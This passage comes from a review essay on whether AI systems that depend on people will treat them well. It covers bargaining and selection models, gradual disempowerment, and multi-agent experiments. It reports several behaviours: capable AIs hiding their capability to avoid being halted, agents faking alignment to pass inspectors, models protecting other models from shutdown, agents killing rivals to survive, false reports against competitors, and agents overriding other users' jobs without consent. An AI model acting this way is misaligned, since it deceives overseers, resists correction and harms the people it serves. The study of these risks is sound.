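Capability doesn't appear in the condition, because κ multiplies both what the AI produces alone and what it produces with help. A far more capable AI would give up the same fraction if it were equally dependent. Higher human productivity makes the condition easier to meet. With s = 20, people need only 0.05 to match their old payoff, and the limit rises to 0.9, where x̄ sets it. At θ = 1, however, the arrangement fails for every value of s, because people add nothing and every unit they hold is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them.

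Even when a mutually beneficial share exists, people may not get it. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people's payoff falls to whichever is larger: what they would have if bargaining failed, or what x̄ gives them. With δ = 0.5 these are 0.32 and 0.39, so people would end up with 0.39, about 62% of their pre-AI payoff, even if the AI could do nothing without them. This result doesn't require the AI to have superhuman ability. A steward that depends on twenty technicians has a reason to keep those technicians working, but that doesn't give it a reason to treat the valley well. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62.3% of them, but the bargain reached one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

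People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them. If forty farms can each supply the same soil data, the steward can buy from whichever asks for the least, and each farm gets only what it would have without a deal. To do better, the farms would have to bargain together. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control an input that the AI needs, such as computing. They stay above their pre-AI payoff without any alignment until θ reaches about 0.92, while the majority already needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If both were the same for the majority as for the 5%, the majority would need no alignment when θ is 0.5.

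People who have nothing to offer may still be able to do damage. Let γ be the AI's loss if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The most it will concede then rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.85, a γ of 0.1 raises this limit from 0.15 to 0.25, which is enough for people who need 0.2. But an AI that concedes more than 0.15 does worse than it would if people didn't exist, so the arrangement depends on a threat and no longer counts as mutualism. The threat also weakens as the AI's potential output grows. If that output rises tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, γ falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

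### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't reduce its payoff, only alignment can keep them above their pre-AI payoff. To leave people x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of its output, which gives people a payoff of about 0.63. A more capable AI gives up more output for the same human gain, so it has to put more weight on that gain. The table shows this using Mohseni's formulas, starting from s = 5.

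| AI capability κ | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | The same, if human productivity grows in step with κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

The numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so 0.84 has no meaning outside the example. The upward trend does apply more widely, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to the AI compared with its worth to people. In the last column, which omits this premise, the requirement stops rising. Mohseni grants that the premise could be false but thinks technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, whereas an open-ended goal can use any amount.

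A separate result doesn't depend on the premise. Suppose people value the ability to correct the AI as well as their consumption, put weight c on that ability, and would correct the AI with probability ρ if they had full control. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and its goal is worth 1 to it, people stay above their baseline only if the AI's alignment, α, is at least ρ/(ρ + c). With c = 0.5, a 10% chance of correction requires an alignment of 0.17, and a 50% chance requires 0.5. More effective oversight requires more alignment because the AI loses more by accepting it. A council that wants to keep its power to rewrite the steward's priorities therefore can't rely on the steward being easy to satisfy.

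### Getting through the transition

People will have to decide how independent to let AI become while they still have leverage over it. Suppose the valley's farmers can stop the water office from replacing its repair crews with robots. Both sides might gain from the robots, but once the crews are gone, the AI steward has little reason to keep the terms it agreed to when it needed the crews. If the farmers expect this, they block the robots and neither side benefits.

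Mohseni models mutual dependence as two bargains with a decision between them. People halt the transition if the later bargain would give them less than the current one. In a worked example where capability rises from 2 to 100, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the later situations examined when alignment is 0, in 86% when it is 0.8, and in none when it is 0.998 or higher. Moderate alignment makes wasteful halts more common here because it improves the current bargain and so gives people more to lose. If the AI could bind itself to later terms, there would be no wasteful halts, even without near-perfect alignment. However, the promise would have to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. People would also get better terms by negotiating the promise early.

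People may also not know when to halt an AI. In Mohseni's model, if people halt any AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weaker, whether or not it is aligned. This result requires that the AI values continuing to operate, that it loses little by hiding its capability, and that capable systems are rare enough for people to carry on after a low test score. Under those conditions, a low score is weak evidence about capability, and catching an AI hiding its capability doesn't prove that it is misaligned. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

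Alignment also has to survive competition among AI systems. Suppose aligned stewards leave 20% of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If inspectors catch 30% of the misaligned stewards and take half their resources, misaligned stewards lose 15% on average. That is less than the 20% that aligned stewards leave to people, so the misaligned ones spread. If inspectors catch 50%, the average loss is 25% and the misaligned stewards die out. This model uses the same calculation as the soybean's sanctions against bacteria that fix no nitrogen, but adds the chance of detection.

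Using AI systems as the inspectors creates a tipping point. Suppose an all-aligned population would catch 80% of misaligned stewards, but this rate falls in proportion to the share of inspectors that are misaligned. With the same costs as before, alignment recovers if fewer than half the stewards are misaligned and collapses if more than half are. The result assumes that stewards that keep more resources are copied more. Developers can reverse it by deliberately copying the aligned stewards, which Mohseni counts as a sanction.

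### Helping people as insurance

In Mohseni's selection model, helping people only puts an AI system at a disadvantage, and only punishment can offset this. Lo and Zhao describe a way that helping could benefit the system. Suppose copies of one company's model run a thousand canals, and a faulty update disables them all at once. People have to restart the copies, and they can choose to start with those that served them well.

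In each cycle of training and release, a copy either puts all its resources into multiplying or uses a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned, regardless of what causes it. A shared failure occurs with probability p per cycle. People restore an aligned copy with probability t and a self-directed copy, which puts everything into multiplying, with probability 1 − t, so t measures how accurately people target aligned copies.

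With c = 0.1, perfect targeting, and twenty cycles with one failure, a family of copies that never helps people dies out at the failure. A family that always helps grows at 90% of full speed in the nineteen normal cycles and loses no members in the failure. A family in which half the copies help grows at 95% of full speed and loses half its members in the failure, but still finishes about 40% larger than the family that always helps. Selection therefore favours the mixture without any system planning it.

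The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t + R)/(2t − 1),

with 0 as the minimum and 1 as the maximum. R is the AI's own capacity to recover from a failure, divided by the capacity people provide. With p = 0.05, c = 0.1, perfect targeting and no self-recovery, f* is 0.5. Lowering the accuracy to 90% reduces it to 0.38, and adding an R of 0.2 reduces it to 0.14. At 90% accuracy f* reaches zero once R is about 0.32. Even perfect targeting fails once R is about 0.53, so alignment can vanish while people still provide most of the recovery capacity. And with no self-recovery at all, f* is zero if accuracy is below about 74%.

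When people restore copies without regard to behaviour (t = 0.5), selection favours no alignment, however much AI depends on people. Aligned copies may help a large and prosperous human population survive, which may allow people to rescue more AI systems. But self-directed copies get the same rescue without making any sacrifice for it. Of the two models' results, this one bears most directly on the idea that an AI which needs people will treat them well. Under selection, it will do so only if people give more help to the systems that treat them well.

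People can also reward good behaviour in normal cycles, without waiting for a disaster. If the bonus B is measured as a fraction of a copy's usual yield, selection favours full alignment whenever (2t − 1)B is at least c. At 90% accuracy (t = 0.9) and a cost c of 0.1, a bonus of 12.5% is enough.

The insurance argument relies on copies choosing independently, which is doubtful for a thousand copies of one model. Lo and Zhao also work out the opposite case, where all the copies act alike in each cycle. The family can then no longer spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same p and c and no self-recovery, 90% accuracy gives full alignment and 85% gives none. If the copies chose independently, the same drop in accuracy would lower the aligned share only from 0.38 to 0.30.

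### How that protection wears away

A family of AI systems could put the resources it now uses to help people into backup servers instead. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours whichever option produces more recovery for the same resources. With 95% accuracy, a resource use of 0.1 and one unit of human help per rescued copy, aligned behaviour produces nine units of recovery per unit of resources. Once self-recovery produces more than nine, selection eliminates alignment entirely instead of reducing it gradually.

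R can rise without any new technology. If only fifty engineers can restart failed stewards, each steward can count on less help when there are ten thousand stewards than when there were a thousand. Lo and Zhao show that if AI can keep growing without human help, this dilution eventually removes the advantage of alignment permanently.

People may stop targeting too. Inspecting stewards costs money, and a valley that never inspects still benefits from the good behaviour that its neighbours' inspections produce. In the model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who target are worse off than those who don't, so they leave fewer descendants and disappear. If they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, targeting can last, but only once enough people do it to make the AI systems noticeably better behaved.

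Lo and Zhao treat targeting as a heritable trait that spreads over human generations. This is hard to accept as a forecast, since people can set up an inspectorate in a year. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on heredity. A council with a tight budget can also free-ride by cutting its inspectors, which is an argument for paying them from a fund that every valley has to support.

Heavier punishment isn't a reliable substitute for accurate inspection. Lo and Zhao give an example in which alignment reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, while inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Honest systems do best only if the penalty for appearing self-directed is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore people do better. Above it, fakers do better, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake and the fakers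 in this example always pass.

Selection may also favour some alignment, but not enough. In the model, aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity shrinks it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If the aligned share stays below a required level and AI can grow quickly enough without human help, the human population falls towards zero. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of parameters with no self-recovery and found enough alignment in 2.4% of them. A 20% bonus for good behaviour raised that to 36.4%. Nobody knows the real parameter values, so comparing the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

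AI's total dependence on people gives them some protection even when AI systems behave badly. If AI can't recover without people, and people's capacity to restore it shrinks as their numbers fall, then an AI population that reduces the human population also reduces its own chances of being restored. Further failures then shrink the AI population, the harm declines, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these assumptions the human population doesn't die out. In one of their simulations, the aligned share stays at 0.20, below the required 0.32. The human population falls, the AI population collapses, and people recover until AI grows again.

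This protects against extinction but not against a long decline, and only if AI has no ability at all to recover by itself. In another set of simulations, AI could recover by itself and had enough capacity to outgrow people. People reached lasting growth within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, with the outcome depending on when failures occurred.

### Institutions that needed people

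The dependence claim can also apply to societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these institutions needed people to function. People steer them openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence that comes from being needed may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

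In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. States have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Ideas have also depended on people, so those that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear too. Ideas that AI systems pass among themselves could outlast the people they harm.

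This influence can fade even if no AI seeks power. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to faster firms that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In the valley, a council funded by the farmers' fees has to hear their complaints, but it could ignore them if its money came from the steward's operator instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might grow richer for a time as their influence shrinks, so living standards would be a poor warning sign. Later, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy.

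This argument relies on history, but the situation it addresses has no precedent. Perhaps the closest comparison is with states funded by oil. Mohseni cites *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, a 2001 article by M. L. Ross, as evidence that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. That fits the argument, but an oil state still needs its people as soldiers and officials, so the comparison shows the effect of losing only one kind of dependence.

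*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress, which it considers very unlikely because society can obstruct the development of technology. If resistance kept AI dependent on people, Mohseni's condition could hold for a long time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument challenges this assurance, because people could keep the vote but have less influence through it if the officials they elect depend on AI firms for revenue and on AI systems to carry out decisions.

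### Comparative advantage

Some economists doubt that AI will make people unnecessary. The writer Noah Smith, whose 2024 essay Mohseni discusses, argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can inspect 20 canal gates or produce software worth $2,000, while a technician's hour can inspect 5 gates or produce software worth $50. The AI is better at both jobs, but each gate it inspects costs $100 in lost software, so the water office gains by paying a technician anything less than $500 an hour to inspect five gates.

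The wage depends on computing staying scarce. If the office can buy unlimited computing for $40 an hour, it can inspect five gates with 15 minutes of computing, so the technician's hour is worth $10. Mohseni reports that the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches the same conclusion for a fully automated economy, where wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. Smith allows that the outcome could be worse if energy can be turned into computing, because it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

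Comparative advantage implies that people add something, so θ is below 1. Mutualism also requires that what they add is worth more than the share they need, and that nobody else can supply it more cheaply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep a role in checking AI's work and deciding what it should aim for, but calls this advantage "strictly provisional" because AI is also getting better at measuring and simulating the world. Mohseni accepts that dependence need not end if new tasks for people keep appearing, as they have before. But horses had no new tasks to move into when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared.

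### Law, and being left alone

Other writers would rely on law. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AI systems with no legal way to pursue their goals have every reason to deceive the people who could shut them down. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips would risk deactivation if it stole, so it would get more paperclips by trading if it could own property and sign contracts. Barnett builds on the work of the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that such rights make repeated, mutually profitable trade possible.

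A critic in the comments answers that an AI will have an incentive to cheat whatever the law allows. An AI gets more paperclips if it can own property, but it may get even more if it also secretly starts a profitable pandemic. The critic adds that human law works because nearly everyone, including most police officers and judges, follows norms without calculating whether to break them. Barnett replies that people follow norms largely because societies have learned to make cheating fail, and that AI systems facing similar problems should adopt similar habits.

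Barnett's argument is strongest for AI that is no more capable than people, as in the paperclip example. Mohseni's objection concerns the more capable AI that comes later. A right to trade restrains an AI only while trading is worth more to it than breaking the rules, and the gains from trading with people shrink to zero as θ approaches 1. Someone then has to enforce the law against a stronger party. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's alignment, while a constraint inside the AI would itself be a kind of alignment. If AI never has goals of its own, the same mathematics applies to the people who control it, with α representing their concern for everyone else.

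*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by including governance in its equations as a stabilising force. Chakraborty proves that humans and AI can then settle into stable coexistence under stated conditions. In the simulations, governed mutualism produces almost no domination, while too little or too much governance can bring domination or stifle development. The result shows what good governance could achieve if it lasted, but not what would keep it in place once AI no longer needed people, which is the question Mohseni raises.

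An AI that doesn't need people might simply leave them alone. Barnett argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less important, much as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today. Mohseni agrees that if an independent AI takes nothing from people, δ is zero and people keep what they had before, though the relationship is no longer mutualism. The two disagree about whether such an AI would want things that people need. Barnett considers the comparison with wild animals, which people harm without hostility by clearing forests, but doubts that AI would treat people that way. In the valley, an independent steward would have no reason to attack the farmers, but it could still ruin them by using the river to cool its data centre.

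Barnett also expects that people could retire comfortably even in bad outcomes, because AI would make the economy so much larger. Mohseni accepts that growth would make people cheap to support, so an AI wouldn't need to care about them as much to provide for them. But growth wouldn't make an AI care, and one that doesn't care still loses output on every unit of resources it leaves to people.

### Whether shared history could supply the care

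*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a source of care that doesn't depend on leverage. An AI would value everyone's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the AI's own identity they carry, including memories, projects and habits. If an AI steward and a farmer had worked together for years and shared a history found nowhere else, protecting the farmer would partly be self-preservation. Membership in a community would then give an AI a reason to care about the other members. Hendrycks therefore regards personalisation and privacy as safety features, and considers a single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike dangerous.

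The proposed formula divides the credit for each piece of information equally among all the parties that hold it. Suppose a tenth of the steward's identity consists of memories that it shares only with one farmer. Each gets half the credit, so the farmer's wellbeing has a weight of 5%. If the water office backs the memories up on eight other systems, ten parties hold them and the farmer's weight falls to 1%. Ordinary backups would therefore reduce the farmer's weight, as would any other way of preserving the steward's history without the farmer. People in the town downstream, who have no history with the steward, would have almost no weight even without backups.

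Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AI systems will come to value others in this way, citing studies in which models favoured systems that resembled them and acted to protect other models from shutdown. Those studies are better evidence of loyalty among AI systems than of loyalty to people.

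## Experiments with groups and populations of AI agents

In a valley with several AI stewards, the stewards might be able to sanction each other, as people could. Those that share water fairly could refuse to trade with one that doesn't. Any protection this gives depends on the fair stewards continuing to enforce the rule as developers update and copy them. A group can also do harm without any member breaking a rule, because individually reasonable choices can add up to a poor result. Researchers have studied both peer restraint and coordination failure in groups of agents that run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

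### Trading only with agents that share

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests peer restraint with a farming game. An AI agent runs each of 100 farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. Two farms have to trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to send to people, who have no other part in the game, and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close each round, and new farms go to existing ones in proportion to what they invested. A farm that sends people half its beer is therefore half as likely to win a new farm as one with the same output that invests all of it.

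Each agent follows a constitution, a list of up to ten short principles that its new farms inherit. After every round, the agent revises the list to record what it has learned. The model also has a 25% chance in each round of rewriting one principle from scratch.

Chassang started populations with four different constitutions. Altruists send people at least half their beer and trade with anyone. Altruistic enforcers send as much but refuse partners who don't commit to sending at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refuse partners who aren't similarly selective about their own partners. Pragmatic enforcers start with the norm enforcers' rules but relax them when sharing declines. If people received less than 40% of the beer in the last round, a pragmatic enforcer asks only that its partner send them some. It also cuts its own contribution from 50% to 30% when its partner has made no commitment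 to share.

The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making every decision.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced | Trades completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
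| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement clearly helped people. But norm enforcers refused so many trades that people got only 60 units more beer from them than from altruistic enforcers, a difference well within chance variation. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades and still sent people a quarter more beer.

Alignment fell over time in every population. By the last 20 rounds, the populations that began as altruists, altruistic enforcers and norm enforcers were each sending people only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic population stayed more aligned than the others throughout. Agents usually gave up their principles about people gradually, by weakening them, attaching conditions or replacing them with notes about which seeds grew best. Many agents kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing, so enforcement continued to reduce output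 when it no longer did people much good.

The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with shares of 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. Pragmatic enforcers also did best in single runs with GPT-5 mini, although norm enforcers did slightly worse than altruistic enforcers in one of the two versions Chassang tried.

### Why strict enforcers disappear

Chassang also analyses a simplified version of the game mathematically. Suppose every agent shares with people and refuses partners who don't, but nobody checks whether partners are selective. An agent then loses nothing if it stops checking whether its partners share. Once enough agents have stopped, selfish ones can find partners and spread. Norm enforcers prevent this by refusing anyone who drops any part of their rule. In a very large population, rare selfish agents find almost nobody to trade with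 and die out.

Smaller populations are less secure. Let s be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to people, and u the fraction of farms that are selfish. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so a selfish farm finds a partner with probability u and invests all its beer, for an average investment of u. A norm enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − u and invests what it has left after sharing, for an average of (1 − s)(1 − u). If s is 0.5, these averages are equal when u is one-third. Chance mutations therefore have to turn only a third of the farms selfish before selection makes the rest selfish too. To reverse the change, mutations would have to turn two-thirds of the farms back into enforcers.

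With ten farms, replaced one at a time, a single selfish farm takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N−1), or about 2.6%. A single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1), or about 0.005%. The ratio of the second probability to the first is (1 − s)^(N−1), or 1/512. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the norm enforcers' long-run share is at most this ratio, about 0.2%. With 20 farms, this limit is about two in a million.

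In the theory, pragmatic enforcers avoid this fate by behaving selfishly while they are few. They trade with everyone and send people nothing, so selfish farms have no advantage over them. They start refusing to trade with other farms only once they make up at least half the population, and start sharing only once they make up at least two-thirds, if s is 0.5. Chassang proves that, in the long run, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic. But while pragmatic enforcers are in the minority, people get nothing, and nobody could tell a pragmatic enforcer from a selfish farm by watching it.

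The proof also assumes that agents regain a lost principle as easily as they lose it. Chassang thinks losing one is easier, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. That would help explain why alignment declined even in the pragmatic population.

All these enforcers must be able to read a partner's constitution before they trade. Chassang calls this a key assumption and notes that outsiders may struggle to verify that an agent applies its published constitution to every decision. A steward could publish generous principles and ignore them. Enforcement also requires production to stay spread across many agents. If one company's system grew the barley and the hops and brewed the beer, no other agent could restrain it by refusing to trade.

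### When agents have to rely on reports

Agents that can't read each other's principles could report bad behaviour instead. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were well behaved. The other half included models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. All of these agents ran on the same Qwen model, and the main experiments lasted 15 rounds.

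Under the simplest mechanism, one report was enough to remove an agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to abuse the reports, and the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. A rival that overfished reduced everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gained by reporting it. Stewards drawing on one river might have a similar reason to report accurately, but a steward upstream might not be harmed if another took too much downstream.

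Ye and Steinhardt got better results by scoring each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism wrongly removed good agents at half the rate of the simple one while catching bad agents equally often. Any such system needs a way to find out which reports were false, which would be hard if the other stewards were the only witnesses.

A community's rules do little to restrain a system that can choose to operate under another community's rules, and some agents may avoid enforcement this way. *PAVE* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained for extended reasoning joined the other group and exploited it.

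### When the majority is wrong

Pressure from peers works in favour of whatever the majority happens to hold. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran populations in which every agent used the same model and supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent learned the opinions of all the others and stated its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

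P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where m is the fraction of agents holding the first opinion minus the fraction holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the probability drops to 6%. The group then settles with about 96% of its members holding the second opinion, although an evenly divided group would have moved toward the first.

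Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their answer joined 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept the new opinion after the 35 left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 such agents shifted the group only temporarily.

De Marzo and colleagues call such a state misaligned because it goes against the group's own leaning, but an opinion can do that without being harmful. The agents also had no evidence except one another's opinions. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) used questions with correct answers. Telling a model to resist its peers made it reject their good corrections as well as their mistakes. Asking it to reason through the question first gave it something to check its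 peers' answers against. A steward would similarly need its own access to the river gauges, because other stewards' agreement that the river is healthy could be just conformity.

### Agents that have to stay alive

An agent that needs resources to survive may have more reason to compete with its neighbours than to look after them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Language-model agents used energy as they moved and died when it ran out. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their instructions described these rules but gave them no goal.

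Agents often shared and reproduced when food was plentiful. The researchers then put pairs of agents next to each other with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that there were only six trials per model and that GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

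In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial. When it crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, they complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of them. Refusing to walk into poison is weak evidence of a survival instinct that would threaten people, since a sensible agent might refuse because it expects to die before finishing the task.

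Masumori and Ikegami suggest using survival pressures to produce what they call ecological and self-organising alignment. Agents that fit society's values would get resources and support, so cooperation would help them survive, and alignment would adapt as society changed. This is close to the dependence claim, but the experiments didn't test it, because the simulated world had no society that could reward agents for good conduct. In the two-agent trials, the attacker killed the only other agent, so no one was left to withhold anything from it. The trials suggest that need without a community able to respond can lead some models to attack. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

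### Teams where nobody is responsible for the result

Peer restraint assumes that some agents misbehave and others notice. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which every agent was cooperative and worked on the same task. They compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

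In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 on average, even with no false alarms.

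Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Anthropic's earlier comparison of AI organisations with single agents had found a smaller gap with a newer model, but in these two tasks the gap did not shrink steadily as models became more capable.

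Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Team members were less likely to test the finished sepsis program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or say it belonged to another agent. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points. It shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

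This calculation can't prove causation, since runs with more testing might have differed in other ways. The remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, usually restored the checking and the safety score. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document from the manager setting out the safety requirements. The document alone made only a modest difference and didn't increase testing. It seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

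Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. More contact between peers was therefore a poor substitute for making one agent responsible. In the recommender task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so other causes must matter. The study covers only Claude models.

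The closest comparison for the valley is separate AI agents for forecasting demand, setting the gates and answering complaints. Each could do its own job well while a farm at the end of the canal ran dry. A person could take the safety lead's role, provided they had the authority to change what any of the agents did.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams shared a task. But if every farmer had a personal AI agent, the agents would act for people with different interests in the same canal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of personal agents with a single coordinator that served all the users. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

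In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose members could message one another achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

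GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A community that judged its agents only by total value would therefore favour the ones that overrode its members.

In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment on a full calendar. When each patient's information arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient on time and rebooked the displaced one in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator. The gap was wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 57% and 93%. When the information arrived all at once, the gap nearly disappeared for three of the five models. Clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95% across all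 the clinic scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%.

In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but that agent had the message in view in only 47–67% of those runs. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

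Most of this is coordination failure. It helped to tell a leader which work mattered most, set a clear procedure, or build a check into the platform, though the best remedy differed between settings. The coordinator also had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly, which a real one might lack. Farmers might hide or exaggerate their needs if the steward also served their rivals.

The results favour embedding one steward that serves the whole valley, as Tang and Green propose, over embedding a personal agent for each farmer, because the steward is more like the coordinator and the personal agents would recreate the team. But the steward would hold more power than any personal agent, and Paliskara and colleagues gave their coordinator no reason to abuse its power.

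### The same model and the same message

Even agents that never interfere with each other can cause trouble by making similar choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads each day. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

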